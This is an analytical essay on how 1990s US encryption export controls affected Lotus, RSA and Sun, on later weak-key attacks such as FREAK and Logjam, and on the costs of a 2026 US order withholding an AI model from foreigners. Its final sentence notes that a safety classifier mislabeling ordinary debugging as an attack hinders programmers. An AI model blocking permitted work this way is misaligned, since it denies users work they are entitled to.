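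A lost first sale could also matter for years. Lotus's marketing data suggested that once about 200 people in a company used Notes, it usually spread to the whole company. Replacing such a program is expensive, so a foreign competitor that made the first sale might keep the customer even after Washington relaxed the rules. The Council cited an earlier study of American embargoes on aircraft and jet engine technology. Those embargoes had encouraged foreign suppliers to build relationships with the affected airlines.

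The controls also harmed companies in ways that did not show up as lost sales. One company waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although officials had called the approval a formality. A large software maker avoided modular design, though it was a sensible approach, because it feared its products would fail the export review if someone could insert stronger encryption at a connection between modules. Small companies without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether.

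### How Lotus, RSA and Sun adapted

Lotus tried to satisfy both the government and its customers. Its American customers had 64-bit keys, while its foreign customers had 40-bit keys. Ozzie told a conference in January 1996 that the foreign customers had "basically lost confidence" in the shorter keys (*Crippled Notes export encryption*, 1996). IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996) quotes him as saying that the company was desperate enough to negotiate a short-term solution.

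Under the deal, foreign customers also got 64-bit keys, but the export version encrypted 24 of those bits with the NSA's public key. The NSA could decrypt those 24 bits and search only the remaining 40, while anyone else had to search all 64, which takes about 17 million times as much work. Foreign customers were therefore better protected than before against everyone except the American government.

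Many Lotus Notes users did not know that the United States held part of their encryption keys. In November 1997 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that Notes had 400,000 to 500,000 users in Sweden, including all 349 members of parliament, 15,000 tax officials and staff at the defence department. Dull (1997) passed on a translation of the report in *The Key Escrow Shoe Drops in Sweden*. The defence department's head of data security said he had not known about the arrangement, and Lotus could not say which American authorities had the keys. The roughly 60 companies that answered a survey by a Swedish business federation firmly opposed depositing keys in the United States.

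Charlie Kaufman, an engineer who worked on the arrangement, was annoyed by talk of a secret key. Kaufman (1999), in *more re Encryption Technology Limits Eased*, pointed out that Lotus had announced the arrangement in a press release and that he had described it in a public talk. But the announcement had evidently not reached the people who depended on the product, and for the Swedish parliament, a foreign government was one of the most important eavesdroppers to keep out.

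RSA Data Security looked for foreign partners. In June 1996 its chief executive, Jim Bidzos, revealed that the Japanese telephone company NTT was selling a pair of chips that applied DES three times and used 1,024-bit RSA keys, well beyond what American companies could freely export. According to Markoff's report, which Young (1996) reposted as *NYT on NTT/RSA Chips*, NTT had sold them to customers in 15 countries, including IBM in the United States. RSA was negotiating to resell the chips to Americans. It had also set up a small Japanese subsidiary the year before and wanted NTT to invest in the subsidiary in exchange for access to RSA's technology.

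An NTT subsidiary had developed and made the chips, so they were a genuinely foreign product, but NTT still wanted RSA's software, which American law controlled. The controls had given a large Japanese company a market in which Americans could not compete freely, but they had not yet made American suppliers unnecessary. RSA later set up an Australian subsidiary, with the Commerce Department's cooperation, to develop and sell strong encryption worldwide, according to WilmerHale's *RSA Data Security Adopts New Encryption Export Strategy*.

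Sun Microsystems, a maker of business computers, had less success with a plan, announced in May 1997, to sell encryption software from Elvis+, a Russian company founded by scientists from the Soviet space programme (CNNfn's *Sun may evade U.S. ban*, 1997). Sun owned a tenth of Elvis+ and planned to supply foreign customers from outside the United States, so that nothing would cross the American border. On the day of the announcement, a trade association cited the deal as proof that the controls would force American companies to look for foreign partners (CCIA's *Sun's Crypto Deal With Russian Company is Clear Evidence*, 1997).

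The product had not shipped by the following March. The Commerce Department had spent nine months investigating whether Sun's engineers had helped the Russians, which would have brought the software under American rules. *Sun to hold Elvis+ export* (EKR, 1998) reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* report in which a Sun executive said that lawyers had told the company it needed no permission. However, Sun was a major supplier to the American government and wanted to be a "good citizen". The American manager who had led the project left to start a competing security company in Europe with the founder of Elvis+, taking on much of its development team.

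### Why the American lead survived

American software companies kept their lead after the controls ended, which is compatible with at least three explanations.

The losses may always have been small. In 1996 officials found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption, and few customers chose a word processor or a database for its encryption. The largest estimates assumed that companies would lose sales of whole computer systems because the encryption was weak, which probably happened only when a customer cared a great deal about security.

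The government may also have changed the rules before the losses grew. The Economic Strategy Institute's five-year forecast ran into 2003, but the government dropped most of the limits in January 2000. The conditions the forecast assumed therefore lasted less than two years, so nobody can test it against what happened. Kehl and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which the Commerce Department and the NSA predicted that some companies' exports would grow by orders of magnitude if they could sell stronger encryption. They also describe how online banking, shopping and medical records later came to depend on strong encryption. Strong encryption became more valuable as these uses grew, but their growth does not show how many customers would have gone to foreign suppliers under the old rules.

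A third possibility is that the losses were real but fell mostly on companies that sold security products. NTT's chips, Brokat's half of the European market for internet banking software and the Software Publishers Association's cases all involve customers for whom encryption was a main reason to buy. This explanation has the best direct evidence. It is also compatible with the second, since losses that began with security products could have spread as online commerce made more customers care about encryption. The record does not support treating the forecasts of tens of billions of dollars as actual losses.

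### Weak keys that outlived the rules

Export-grade encryption caused trouble again in 2015, fifteen years after companies had stopped needing it. Software for secure web connections still included the weak options to work with old programs, and researchers found ways to make modern browsers use them.

The first attack, called FREAK, exploited weak RSA keys. An RSA public key contains a large number made by multiplying two secret primes, and an attacker breaks it by finding the primes. This is much easier than trying every possible value, so RSA keys have to be far longer than the cipher keys discussed so far. Export-grade RSA keys had 512 bits. Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, puts the cost of breaking one at about $100. The attacker needs a position on the network between the browser and the website, and the attack then works as follows:

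1. The browser asks for ordinary strong encryption. The attacker changes the request to ask for the export-grade kind.
2. A website that still supports it replies with a 512-bit RSA key.
3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the short key even though it never asked for one.
4. The browser uses the short key to encrypt the secret that will protect the rest of the connection. The attacker, having broken the key, reads the secret and can then read or alter everything the two sides send.

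The bug affected Safari, Internet Explorer and some versions of Chrome. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade RSA on 3 March 2015, the day the attack was announced. A week later the share had fallen to 6.5%, but the vulnerable sites still included those of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

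The second attack, Logjam, targeted Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on a key over an open network. Both sides calculate with a large shared prime, and the export-grade version used primes of only 512 bits. The attack exploited a flaw in the standard rather than a browser bug. The website's reply did not show whether it belonged to an export-grade or an ordinary connection. Most of the attacker's work depends only on the prime, and most of the vulnerable servers used the same one, so an attacker could spend about a week on that prime and then break each connection in under a minute. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) found that the attack affected every modern browser.

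A third attack, DROWN, followed in 2016. It used the export-grade ciphers in the 1995 version of the standard to attack modern connections, and it could work even against an up-to-date server if that server shared its RSA key with an older one.

| Attack | Vulnerable sites with browser-trusted certificates | Vulnerable sites among the million most popular domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FREAK, March 2015 | 36.7% | 9.6% |
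| Logjam, May 2015 | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| DROWN, March 2016 | 22% | 25% (sites with trusted certificates only) |

These percentages measure exposure, not how many people lost data. The export rules were only one cause, since programmers made the mistakes that FREAK exploited and website operators left the old options switched on for years. Still, Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before engineers designed the standard in the mid-1990s. The extra steps for choosing between strong and weak keys complicated the standard, and this complexity harmed people who had never needed a weak key, including many Americans, whom the export limits were never meant to cover.

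In July 2023 the Dutch security company Midnight Blue disclosed a similar weakness in police radios. TETRA, a European radio standard used by emergency services, includes a cipher called TEA1 that nominally has an 80-bit key. The cipher reduces this key to an effective length of 32 bits, short enough for an ordinary computer to find it in minutes. Crypto Museum reports that one of the developers said this was necessary to get the cipher approved for export.

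The standard's representatives denied that the weakness was a backdoor and said that export regulations determined the strength of the encryption. Schneier (2023), in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, replied that this was the very definition of a backdoor. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* makes the more useful objection that a cipher with an openly declared 32-bit key would have met the same export limit. The rules may therefore explain why the cipher was weak, but not why its buyers saw an 80-bit key. TETRA's weakness is also not clearly a cost of the American controls, since other governments had their own export rules.

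A restriction on a hosted AI model should have fewer lasting effects than encryption export controls did. Anthropic could restore Fable 5 for everyone at once, whereas nobody could recall the old web servers. But software that people write with a weaker model stays in use after the better one returns, along with any flaws the better model would have found.

### Reactions to the June 2026 order

Graylin and Rosenwasser make the fullest case that the June order lost the United States business and trust. On 13 June, the day after Lutnick's letter, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that let anyone download and use it, and promoted it as available across borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American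 defence contractor, advised customers abroad to use open-weight models so that they would control their own systems.

Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was a coincidence. That is plausible for the advertising, and Sakana's slogan plainly refers to export controls. It cannot be true of the models, because nobody trains and tests a large model overnight. At most, the order affected when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and how the company described it. US government testers later found GLM-5.2 worse at coding than an older Claude model, so a customer who switched from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2 gave up some quality to be sure of keeping access.

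The usage figures are even weaker evidence of an effect. On OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser published these numbers on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order, so nearly all of the rise must have come earlier. They also cite the Emirati model K2-Think as an example of countries building on Qwen, but it came out in September 2025, before the order.

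OpenRouter's traffic is a poor measure of lost revenue. Its customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and cheap models attract large jobs. If the Chinese models hypothetically cost a tenth as much per word as the others, they would earn about 14% of the revenue with 61% of the traffic.

The direct loss from the order was probably modest. Fable 5 was unavailable for about eighteen days, and customers could use Anthropic's older models instead. It had been on sale for only three days before that, so few customers could have come to depend on it, although some, such as Legion LegalTech, said the interruption threatened their business.

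Lost trust could cost more, even if customers stay. Suppose a foreign company believes that each year it has a 5% chance of suddenly losing its American model, which would cost it $10 million. It should be willing to pay up to $500,000 a year for a second supplier that would prevent the loss. Some of that money would go to models from China or the company's own country, even if the American one never went offline again. Before the June order, most customers would presumably have thought the risk much smaller.

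Commentators in allied countries and in Washington expected damage of this kind. Chatham House called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety and governance at a pivotal time. Lewis, writing for CEPA, said doubts about the United States as a partner and its companies as suppliers were justified. These judgments date from the first weeks and do not measure how many customers acted on such doubts. A better test would compare Anthropic's foreign sales before and after the order with those of an American competitor whose models stayed online. Even that would be hard to interpret, because Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July and the order probably made customers wary of all American suppliers.

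The order could also drive researchers out of the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures showing that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the country trained abroad, and that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading companies were born abroad. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of these companies' engineers out of their own models. They overstate the effect, because many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the order does not cover. But those it does cover are often recent arrivals, who may find it easiest to leave.

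### The cost of withholding code generation

A ban on giving foreigners AI that writes code would cost the United States export sales. If providers could not tell foreigners from Americans and so shut everyone out, as Anthropic did in June, American programmers would lose the AI too.

The domestic loss would be smaller than the amount of AI-written code suggests, because writing code is only part of producing software. People also have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and persuade someone to use it. Suppose writing code takes a share w of the work behind a finished program, and AI makes that part k times as fast. The number of finished programs then rises by a factor of

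1 / (1 − w + w/k).

| Share of the work that is writing code (w) | Gain if AI doubles the speed (k = 2) | Gain if AI makes it five times as fast (k = 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 11% | 19% |
| 40% | 25% | 47% |

In the bottom right case, programmers write code five times as fast but finish less than 50% more programs. The true gain could be lower if reviewers cannot keep up or if few people want the extra programs. It could be higher if AI also speeds up testing and review.

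Suppose a country has a million programmers who each cost their employers $150,000 a year, and their work without AI is worth what it costs, or $150 billion in total. The gains in the table would then be worth $17 billion to $71 billion a year. Losing every AI coding tool for eighteen days would cost the country roughly $0.8 billion to $3.5 billion. The June order cost much less because programmers still had other models. A permanent ban that covered Americans would cost the full annual amount every year.

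If the ban affected only foreigners, American programmers would keep these gains and the main loss would be exports. Foreign customers could move to Kimi K3.1 Pro for most everyday programming. An AI company that lost them could sell some of the freed computing power to other customers, whereas a software company that loses a sale has no freed capacity to resell. The loss to the country would therefore be smaller than the lost foreign sales, at least while computing power was scarce.

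Restricting code generation would put sales at risk well beyond coding products. In the 1990s, computer makers' estimate of the sales at risk from encryption controls grew tenfold when they counted whole systems as well as encryption products. Counting whole systems was doubtful for encryption, because most customers would buy a good system with weak encryption. It is more reasonable for code generation, because many customers buy general-purpose models largely to write software, and AI agents write code to do other work. A foreign company that could no longer use an American model to make a sales chart or write a database query would have good reason to stop using it for letters and translations too.

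Restricting exploit writing should cost far less, because few customers buy a model for that. The direct losses would fall mainly on companies that sell security tools and services, as they seem to have under the encryption controls. Ordinary programmers would still be hindered somewhat whenever a classifier mislabeled their debugging as an attack.
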